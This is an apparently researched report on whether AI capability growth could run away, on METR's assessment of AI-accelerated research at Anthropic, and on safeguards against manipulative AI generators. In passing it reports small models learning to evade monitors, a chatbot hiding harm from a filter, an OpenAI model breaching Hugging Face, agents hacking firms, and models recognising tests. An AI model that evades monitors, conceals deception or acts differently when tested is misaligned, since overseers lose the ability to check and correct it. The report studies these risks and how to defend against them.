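This kind of extension is safer than one over future models because only the number of queries changes. The model's parameters stay the same, and the additional queries come from the same source as the first ones. Extreme-value theory also gives a reason for the shape of the line, and the researchers could draw new samples and repeat the forecast as often as they liked. A forecaster of AI progress has a single history, with a few dozen models that differ in size, data and training methods, and no theory of why their horizons should follow any particular curve.

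The advantage disappears when conditions change. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to a thousand times as large as the sample, but real ones can be millions of times as large. They did not study attackers who change their queries after seeing what works. A generator that learns from people's reactions also has new parameters after every update. When Anthropic retrained its assistant roughly once a week, the developers would have had to measure the probabilities again about every week to keep such a forecast valid.

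Extrapolating a growth curve also requires knowing what to measure. None of the tests that could have stopped the release of OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update covered sycophancy, so they provided no sycophancy figures to extrapolate.

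## What it would take for growth to run away

A capability that grows tenfold every year is growing fast, but its doubling time never changes. In runaway growth, the growth rate rises with the level already reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last. One equation covers both cases:

dC/dt = kC^φ

C is the level of capability, dC/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) describes how strongly progress feeds on itself: when C rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about φ%. If C and k are both 1 at the start, the equation gives these results:

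| φ | Level at time 1 | Level at time 1.9 | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 41% longer than the last |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | Always the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | 29% shorter than the last |

With φ = 1.5, the level is 1/(1 − t/2)², which grows without limit as t approaches 2. In the *AI 2027* curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a φ of about 1.15.

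Fast growth is not evidence that φ exceeds 1. If φ is 0.5 but k is 100, capability reaches 2,601 at time 1, while the runaway system in the table reaches only 4 and does not overtake it until time 1.98. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction in a model of AI research, in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself and can start to amplify itself before anybody notices a speed-up.

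No real system follows the formula to infinity. At time 1.9 the runaway system is gaining 8,000 units of capability per unit of time. Something it needs, such as users, electricity or finished experiments, will run short, and φ will then fall. In practice, runaway growth means a period in which φ is above 1, and how much capability rises depends on how long that period lasts.

The value of φ also depends on the unit used for C. If a time horizon has a constant doubling time, φ is 1 when C is the horizon in hours and 0 when C is the logarithm of the horizon.

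*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates a feedback loop's contribution to φ by multiplying the responses along the loop. Suppose 1% more capability brings 0.5% more users, and 1% more users make improvement 0.4% faster. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to φ. If several loops affect the same quantity, their contributions add up.

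### More users and more reactions

A more gripping generator might draw more users, and developers could use those users' reactions to make it even more gripping. Let C be the number of reactions collected so far. Then φ exceeds 1 only if a 1% increase in C makes new reactions arrive more than 1% faster.

This condition is hard to meet because developers learn less from each extra reaction. In Aouad and colleagues' simplified model, developers can gain at most 5.4 standard deviations from a million comparisons, and a further 1% of comparisons adds only 0.01/5.4, or about 0.002. If progress follows that limit, φ exceeds 1 only if each further standard deviation multiplies the audience by more than e^5.4, or about 220. At a thousand comparisons, a factor of about 50 would be enough, so the condition gets harder to meet as reactions accumulate. If each standard deviation doubled the audience,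 which would be a remarkable success for most products, φ would be about 0.13 at a million comparisons.

Runaway growth is more likely when a few outputs do far better than the rest, as when an occasional post reaches millions of people. If the best result grows as the square root of the number of reactions, φ exceeds 1 when the audience grows faster than the square of that result. For φ to exceed 1, a generator whose posts spread twice as far would need to attract more than four times as many users.

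We don't know whether any real product meets this condition. Meta's trial of AdLlama measured clicks per view, not whether better advertisements brought more people to Facebook. But the audience for any product is limited. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and four more doublings would take it to roughly the population of the world. Each person could also spend more time with it, but only up to 24 hours a day.

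A company can spend the revenue from its users on computing power and on data from paid experts, so its product can improve even if it can learn little more from ordinary users' reactions. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could run away by itself if revenue responded strongly enough to capability, and capability to the computing power and data that revenue buys. They think such effects are obviously present in individual AI companies already. However, the leading companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, so their growth so far reflects investors' expectations more than the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the large economic loops to be slower than the one through AI research.

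### Simulated people

Developers could get around the shortage of human attention by using language models to simulate readers. A simulated reader responds within seconds, however many outputs it is shown. This raises k, because the generator no longer has to wait for feedback, but it doesn't by itself raise φ, because a simulation contains limited information about real people. Once the generator has learned that information, further reactions teach it only about the simulation.

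φ would exceed 1 only if improving the generator also improved the simulation, without a matching increase in data from people. That is conceivable, since a stronger language model might be better at both generating and simulating.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in another courtroom game built from the Old Bailey records. They gave language models mathematical rules for how a juror's beliefs should change. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the defendant is guilty, then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives 50%. A cautious juror who moves only half as far ends at 35%. A juror who underweights the starting odds by taking their square root ends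 at 67%.

Large models could follow such rules when a prompt stated them, while small ones could not. Reinforcement learning reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% on versions of the rules that they had not trained on. Better models can therefore produce better simulations. But even a model that can imitate any of the three jurors needs information from people to determine which one a real person resembles. Without a stated rule, the large models behaved roughly like ideal reasoners, which people often are not.

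Simulations can match people on average and still be poor at choosing individual texts. El and Zou's simulated customers preferred the trained model's sales pitches almost exactly as often as real people did, but the reward model that Lee and colleagues used for promotional emails ranked the eventual winner 19th. If simulated and real reactions correlate at 0.5 and effects follow a bell curve, the draft with the best simulated score out of 10,000 has a true effect about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Testing 100 drafts on real people, without measurement error, would find one 2.5 standard deviations above it.

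The simulation becomes even less reliable when a generator learns to exploit it. If a prosecutor discovers a weakness like the credulity of Wei and colleagues' juror, its score will rise quickly. Its developers could mistake this for rapid progress in persuading people until they test it on real people.

A more varied audience may help. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade listeners who followed a range of rules, and these models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on ideal reasoners. The advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini, which suggests that the models learned something more general than how to exploit one listener. But GPT-5-mini is also a language model, so somebody must still keep checking the simulation against people. Human attention therefore remains the nearest bottleneck for this loop, though the loop might need much less of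 it than training on real reactions does.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research doesn't need an audience. Better models do more of the work of building their successors, including future generators. Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in AI research by algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, developers need half the computing power to reach the same capability.

Research progress does not normally run away. In industries from farming to semiconductors, improvements have become harder to find, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could supply that effort. Whether growth then runs away depends on three responses: how much greater efficiency raises capability, how much greater capability raises research effort, and how much greater research effort raises efficiency. If the product of these responses is above 1 with the number of researchers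 and chips held fixed, φ is also above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Historically, research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. To keep the loop going, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

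They estimated the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. The product of the three responses is then about 0.6, so research would slow down unless people kept adding researchers and chips.

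Even the 9% may be too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their speed-up and research also needs computing power for experiments. But it is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out the loop becoming self-sustaining soon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most detailed outside evidence on this loop. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building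 AI*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks and compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

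METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted information that it said "could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra points out that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause.

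Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold in July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

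### One speed-up or the first of many

A twofold speed-up could mean that k doubled once, or that the growth rate has begun to rise with capability and will keep rising. METR's figures alone are not enough to tell which.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist argues for the first in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company had a single speed-up, with roughly steady progress before and after it. AI agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so perhaps Anthropic's was also due to reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI did.

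This explanation fits the public data well, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But it does not explain METR's judgement that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up now. That judgement rests on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

If METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that if algorithmic progress has sped up but growth in computing power has not, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times the labour, because the easiest ideas have already been found, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report working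 about twelve times as fast.

Other measures give lower figures. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that the increase in code implies researchers are working more than twice as fast, though some colleagues disagree.

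Self-reported productivity gains rose from fourfold in April 2026 to about twelvefold in November. A threefold increase in research effort would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point if the models had gained no more than about 7 points in those seven months. The index had been rising by roughly a point a month, so on these figures the loop would be close to sustaining itself. But if experiments matter as much as labour, tripling the researchers' speed raises research effort only by a factor of √3. The limit then falls to between 3 and 4 points, and the loop would be well short of sustaining itself. The survey figures are people's guesses about their own productivity, so they can't support a firmer conclusion.

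Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Davidson now thinks that capability gains produce much more research labour than previously seemed likely, but has barely changed position on how far extra labour can replace computing power. Davidson considers runaway growth more likely than before, but writes that it "could still go either way". Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if φ stayed below 1.

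### Compute and the time experiments take

Computing power is probably the nearest bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. Adding AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to share the same chips. Davidson argues that METR's result counts against the most extreme version of this worry, that extra labour would barely help, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. The result does not test the more moderate possibility that a chip shortage would keep progress from accelerating beyond several times today's pace.

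Some algorithms may also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until developers have more chips.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the work. If training has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect this uneven help to produce growth spurts, in which φ exceeds 1 for a while and then drops. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets.

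*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes that when research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If a new model takes three months to train and test, this can happen at most four times a year. Even with a tenfold gain per cycle, growth would then be exponential and very fast, but it would not reach infinity by a fixed date. However, several organisations that share improvements can form a self-amplifying system even if none of them would be one alone.

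A runaway in AI research would raise some harmful capabilities more than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter elsewhere, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon. Hacking resembles the narrow kind because success is easy to check. Even a much better research system would have to learn persuasion from people's slow, noisy reactions or from a simulation of them.

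### Defenders who learn

Attackers' gains do harm only to the extent that defenders fail to match them. If an attacker's capability doubles every four months and the defenders' capability doubles every five, the ratio between the two doubles only every 20 months. If both double at the same rate, the ratio stays constant and the attacker gains no advantage, however fast they grow.

If growth is exponential, a delay in defense keeps attackers ahead by only a constant factor. If defenders can always do what attackers could do two months earlier, and both double their capabilities every four months, that factor is 2^(2/4), or about 1.4. In runaway growth, the doubling time shrinks, but the time needed to install an update or warn the public may not. With the same two-month delay, attackers would be ahead by a factor of four if capabilities doubled every month, and by a factor of about sixteen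 if they doubled every two weeks.

Head starts also matter more when φ is higher. Suppose attackers start 10% ahead and both sides follow the equation at the beginning of this section, with k = 1. By time 1.9, the lead has shrunk to 5% if φ is 0.5, and it is still 10% if φ is 1. If φ is 1.5, the attackers are about 200 times as capable as the defenders. Defenders would have the same advantage if they started ahead, for example because a developer gave security teams a new model before releasing it to everyone else.

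Security teams can use the same models as attackers, so faster AI research could speed up both sides. Ordinary readers learn from experience and from one another, and they don't learn faster with each new model. They can stop reading, though, even if they don't understand the latest trick. That works against a forum chatbot whose insults everyone can see, but people can learn only from attacks they notice. Williams and colleagues' chatbot misled only the users who seemed gullible, so the other 98% saw nothing they could warn others about.

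## Safeguards at each step of the loop

A generator's audience can't be the main defence against it if the people it misleads don't notice. The developer can change what the model is rewarded for, limit how much each update changes it, and test new versions before releasing them widely. Platforms and governments can restrict how widely the outputs spread.

| Step in the loop | Safeguards | Main weakness |
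|---|---|---|
| Objective | Do not reward raw reactions; penalise deception | Training may favour deception that the detector misses |
| Update | Limit KL divergence; stop early; require human approval | A small average change can hide a large one for a few users |
| Release | Test on real participants; release in stages; roll back | Tests are slow and may measure the wrong thing |
| Spread | Limit automated accounts; disclose that the speaker is an AI | Fraudsters ignore the rules |

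### Changing what earns a reward

The forum chatbot earned 0.4 points for an average insult because its owner counted every reply, including the furious ones. The owner could instead ask readers a week later whether the exchange had been worth their time, or reward only answers that somebody has checked. These signals take more work to collect, arrive later, and are still fallible. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, even readers who earned more for being right accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

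The owner could also penalise insults directly. Calm comments earn 0.1 points, so they become the better choice once the penalty exceeds 0.3. If an automated detector catches only 60% of insults, the penalty must exceed 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

Now suppose the chatbot finds a sarcastic style that draws just as many replies, but the detector catches it only 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, sarcasm earns 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.375, so training moves the chatbot towards it. If the detector also flags 2% of calm comments by mistake, the penalty must be raised above 10 for sarcasm to score lower than calm comments, and at that level calm comments also lose points on average.

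A penalty can teach a model to conceal harmful behavior. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their chatbot's training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and talked users out of booking instead. An October 2025 experiment in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, found that small models could learn to evade larger models monitoring them.

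However, penalties do not always lead to concealment. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom game, the penalty more than halved the number of forbidden strategies used, and human checks supported that count.

Developers can also keep a second detector out of training, so that the generator is not rewarded for evading it, and use it only to check the results, as Meta did with its second reward model. If the first detector finds less and less deception while the second finds as much as before, the generator has probably learned to hide deception from the first. This check weakens with use, because a developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one that the second detector rates least deceptive is applying best-of-10 selection, which also favors versions that the detector wrongly rates as honest.

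OpenAI has begun to change its rewards in this direction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes improving the company's reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. OpenAI published no measurements of the effect with the announcement.

### Limiting each update

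The usual limit on KL divergence applies to the average over all conversations, which can hide a large change for a few people.

Suppose a chatbot originally gives harmful encouragement one time in 1,000, and after training always gives it to the 2% of users who seem gullible. For those users, the divergence is at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the chatbot's behavior toward everyone else stays the same, the average across all users can be as low as 0.02 × 6.9 = 0.14, a tenth of the divergence from choosing the best of 10 outputs. Developers who want to catch this kind of targeting have to look at the conversations that changed most as well as the average.

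Stopping training early also limits how much the model changes, but the reward model's score is a poor guide to when to stop. A developer could instead check samples of the model's outputs and stop when too many are deceptive, but this requires large samples. If people check 500 outputs and find no deception, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 6,000 deceptive outputs per million.

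Somebody must also be able to stop the training at any hour. After their overnight accident with GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would let any rater stop the training. OpenAI introduced something similar in August 2026 for training its most capable models with tools. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

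This system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. It does not look for manipulation, but the same procedure could stop a generator that had started to deceive people. It protects only the runs it covers. Earlier in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

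For a chatbot that learns from its users, a developer could also require a person's approval before new feedback changes the public version. Weekly updates would require 52 decisions a year, and approval could easily become a formality. OpenAI's staff approved the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because users seemed to like it, even though some expert testers were uneasy about it. Approval is more useful when the people deciding have evidence that did not come from the reward and have agreed beforehand on what would make them refuse.

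### Testing and releasing in stages

Developers can get some of that evidence by testing a new version on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm even if it fails, so these tests should record the model's tactics as well as their effects.

Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to volunteers, so these trials measure small changes with modest stakes. A small effect on each person may add up to a large one across a society, but the trials can't show how a model would affect someone in a crisis.

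Trials also need many people. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 800 people per version for a 2-point difference between two versions of a model to be twice its standard error. If the trial takes two weeks and the developer updates the model weekly, two newer versions will be ready before the results are in. Developers can run automated tests on every version and reserve human trials for larger changes.

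A staged release can catch problems that the trials miss. If an update raises the rate of harmful replies from 2 to 4 in 1,000, about 6,000 conversations with each version are enough to detect the increase by the same standard. Limiting the GPT-4o update to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have exposed about 5 million people and supplied far more than 6,000 conversations.

OpenAI would not have caught the problem with that release from numbers alone, because it was not counting sycophantic replies. Staging works only if the developer measures the relevant harm, waits for the result and is willing to stop.

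If harm gets through, the developer can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did in about a day. A rollback protects future users but doesn't undo the effects the model has already had on people. In the Levers trials, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained after a month. A rollback also requires the developer to control every copy of the model.

### Slowing the spread

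Platforms can reduce harm without knowing how a generator works. If each account costs $1 to create and may contact 20 strangers, each contact costs a fraudster an extra 5 cents. A fraudster who deceives one stranger in 1,000 then pays an extra $50 per victim. If a better generator deceives two in 1,000, the extra cost falls to $25, and the platform would have to halve the limit to 10 strangers to bring it back to $50. Such limits also depend on finding the automated accounts, and the University of Zurich's bots ran on Reddit for months.

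The law can require disclosure instead. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm WSGR, anyone who publishes deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must also disclose that AI was used to make them. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the code of practice on how to do this is voluntary, but the duties are binding.

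Telling people that they are talking to an AI does not stop it from persuading them. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and a single open conversation still changed many of their minds. Disclosure should help more when the persuader relies on a false identity. The Zurich bots posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and a label would have exposed both. But people who intend to commit fraud are unlikely to label their bots.

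### Thresholds for manipulation at Google and OpenAI

Some AI companies have set capability thresholds in advance. They test new models against these thresholds and promise stronger safeguards, or a delay, when a model reaches one.

OpenAI's thresholds for hacking have already had this effect. In August 2026, preliminary tests suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest level, Critical. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level and required stronger safeguards for release, as described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

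No result on persuasion could trigger these rules. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 did track persuasion, along with hacking, weapons and autonomy, and rated each risk on a scale from low to critical. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release a model with more than medium risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, without explaining which ones it failed, and argued that many of the risks from persuasion need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*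 (2025), the company now handles persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The evidence on persuasion partly supports this decision. Most of the effect in the trials against debaters had worn off within ten months, so the harm may be neither immediate nor irreversible. But voters who change their minds after an election cannot take back their votes. The severity criterion also excludes harm that is small for each person but affects millions.

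Google made the opposite decision in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", with severe harm as a likely result. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for harmful manipulation, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

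The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the level but labels it exploratory. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold for each critical level and assesses a model more closely once it passes that threshold. If the model has reached the critical level, Google releases it only after reviewing a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

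The framework does not specify how large a change in belief is "substantial", so a reader can't tell whether the average shift of 13.9 points by the models that outperformed debaters would be enough. Google can also accept a risk if competitors' models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little danger.

The two companies agree more than their decisions suggest. Google recommends only moderate security for models at the manipulation level, partly because it expects the harm to come slowly and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI has had to return to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, which includes harmful manipulation among four major risks. But the framework sets danger levels only for the other three, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The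 company expects to learn more from monitoring released models than from testing them beforehand.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but had not published a replacement by early December. It did update the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to show a model what to do in difficult cases.

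Both companies' definitions of harmful manipulation focus on people who deliberately use a model to manipulate others. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users because they reward flattery might never reach Google's level, even if it slightly harms many of them. OpenAI's promise to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release covers this case more directly than either definition.

### The European Union's rules

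European law depends less on intent. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques whose objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. A company could therefore break the law with a chatbot that had learned from ratings to manipulate people, even if nobody at the company intended it. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

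Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This threshold excludes much of what researchers can measure. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately counted smaller effects, partly because anyone testing a model before release has to judge its behaviour without waiting for somebody to get hurt.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, governments reported that they had little practical experience of the bans, and some had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce them. Most saw no need to change the list of banned practices. The Commission thinks the bans may already cover the most harmful self-help chatbots and the worst cases of addictive design,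 but it plans to keep monitoring both.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, and can show that they meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. The code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and companies that sign it agree to assess and reduce these risks. This explains why OpenAI's governance framework includes manipulation a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion in its own separate framework. But the code leaves companies a lot of freedom in practice, since OpenAI names the risk without setting a level at which it would act.

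Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and restrict sales. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR notes that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and that most models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first prominent cases concern hacking, not manipulation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, though lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. In early December the EU was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It remains untested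 how a regulator would prove that a chatbot had impaired somebody's judgement and that significant harm was likely.

### How often to test

A threshold protects people only if the developer discovers in time that a model is near it. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between tests T months apart. The safety margin, the ratio of the dangerous level to the level that raises the alarm, must be at least that large.

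The doubling times in this table are AISI's two estimates for hacking and METR's November 2026 estimate for software and AI research:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alarm level if 167 hours is dangerous | Time to grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 99 hours | 4.7 months |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 69 hours | 2.7 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 53 hours | 2.1 months |

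These margins are the minimum needed if measurement is perfect and the response is instant. If the developer needs two months to install new safeguards, capability grows for eight months rather than six, and at the fastest rate the margin rises to 4.7. If the test can also underestimate a model's capability by a factor of two, the margin doubles to 9.3, and the alarm would have to sound at about 18 hours.

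An uncertain doubling time makes any fixed testing schedule risky. Suppose a developer expects capability to double every 4.7 months, tests every six months, and sets a 2.4-fold margin between the alarm level and the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 3.6 months instead, a model just below the alarm level at one test becomes dangerous after 4.6 months, about six weeks before the next test. If it doubles every 8 months, the developer only tests earlier than necessary. Underestimating the growth rate could therefore do far more harm than overestimating it.

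The developer can avoid relying on the forecast by basing the timing of tests on measured progress. For example, it could run a quick automated test every week and begin a full assessment whenever the result has risen by half since the last full assessment. Full assessments would then come every 4.7 months at the slowest growth rate in the table and every 2.1 months at the fastest.

Progress also comes in jumps. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.4 times its estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier. A developer should therefore test every substantially new model before release, whatever the trend. A calendar limit is still a useful backstop, because the cheap test might not cover every ability.

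Both companies' rules already combine these approaches to some extent. Google checks for a significant rise in capability after a model's later training, and may test more often if fast progress erodes the safety margin. At least every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. The six-month check alone would be too slow if capability doubled every 3.6 months and the safety margin were less than a factor of 3.2.

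Persuasion has grown more slowly between generations of models. If belief shift rises by a third each year, it grows by only about 15% in six months. But a generator that learns from reactions can change much faster. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors were fabricating heavily within 100 training steps, and GPT-4o became sycophantic in a single update. For these systems, each model update should trigger a test.

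### Tests that stop working

All of these safeguards depend on tests that can still distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. METR's and AISI's tasks became too easy for the best models in 2026, so a developer could not have used them to tell exactly when a model passed a higher threshold.

The tests may also stop measuring how models normally behave. In November 2026, METR published an experiment in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. According to METR's summary, recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a situation looked fake. A model that recognises a test of its honesty might be more honest during the test than with the public.

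When a test can no longer rule out danger, a developer can assume that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has done this in some cases. This policy gives the company a reason to build harder tests, because inadequate tests lead to stricter safeguards. However, OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, so it cannot apply the policy there.

Trials with real people are less likely to have either problem. The average belief shift they measure is still well below the maximum, and a conversation with a real volunteer may look less artificial to a model than a scripted scenario. The trials' main drawbacks are cost and delay.

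### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards assume that a company controls the model. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't monitor their copies, add a penalty or restore an earlier version. This includes the small model that matched a version of GPT-4o in the Levers trials with help from a reward model.

The original developer's last chance to act is before it releases a model's parameters. OpenAI plans to fine-tune a model during testing if it intends to publish the parameters, because attackers could do the same. This gives a better idea of what others could make the model do, but only with the methods known at the time. Google allows itself to accept lower security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

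The law still applies to people who use open models. The EU bans the use of manipulative systems as well as their sale, though this does little against an anonymous fraudster in another country. Limits on automated accounts are more promising, because they work the same way whichever model wrote the messages. They also slow learning, even for a fraudster who starts with somebody else's persuasive model, because a generator that reaches fewer people collects fewer reactions to learn from.

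### Protecting legitimate persuasion

Rules against persuasion can also restrict people who have done nothing wrong. Doctors, charities and political campaigns all try to change people's minds, and small campaigns may need AI systems more than rich campaigns do. OpenAI's restrictions on campaigning and lobbying apply to honest arguments as well as dishonest ones.

A rule can avoid much of this by targeting the method of persuasion instead of its effect. Wei and colleagues penalised fabrication and coercion, which left their prosecutors free to win by logical argument. The EU's ban likewise applies only to manipulative techniques that are likely to cause harm, so an honest message is not illegal just because it is very persuasive. Clear fraud is the easiest case. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes AI-generated advertisements that misled people with false demonstrations of what products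 could do, and banning these would hardly restrict political debate.

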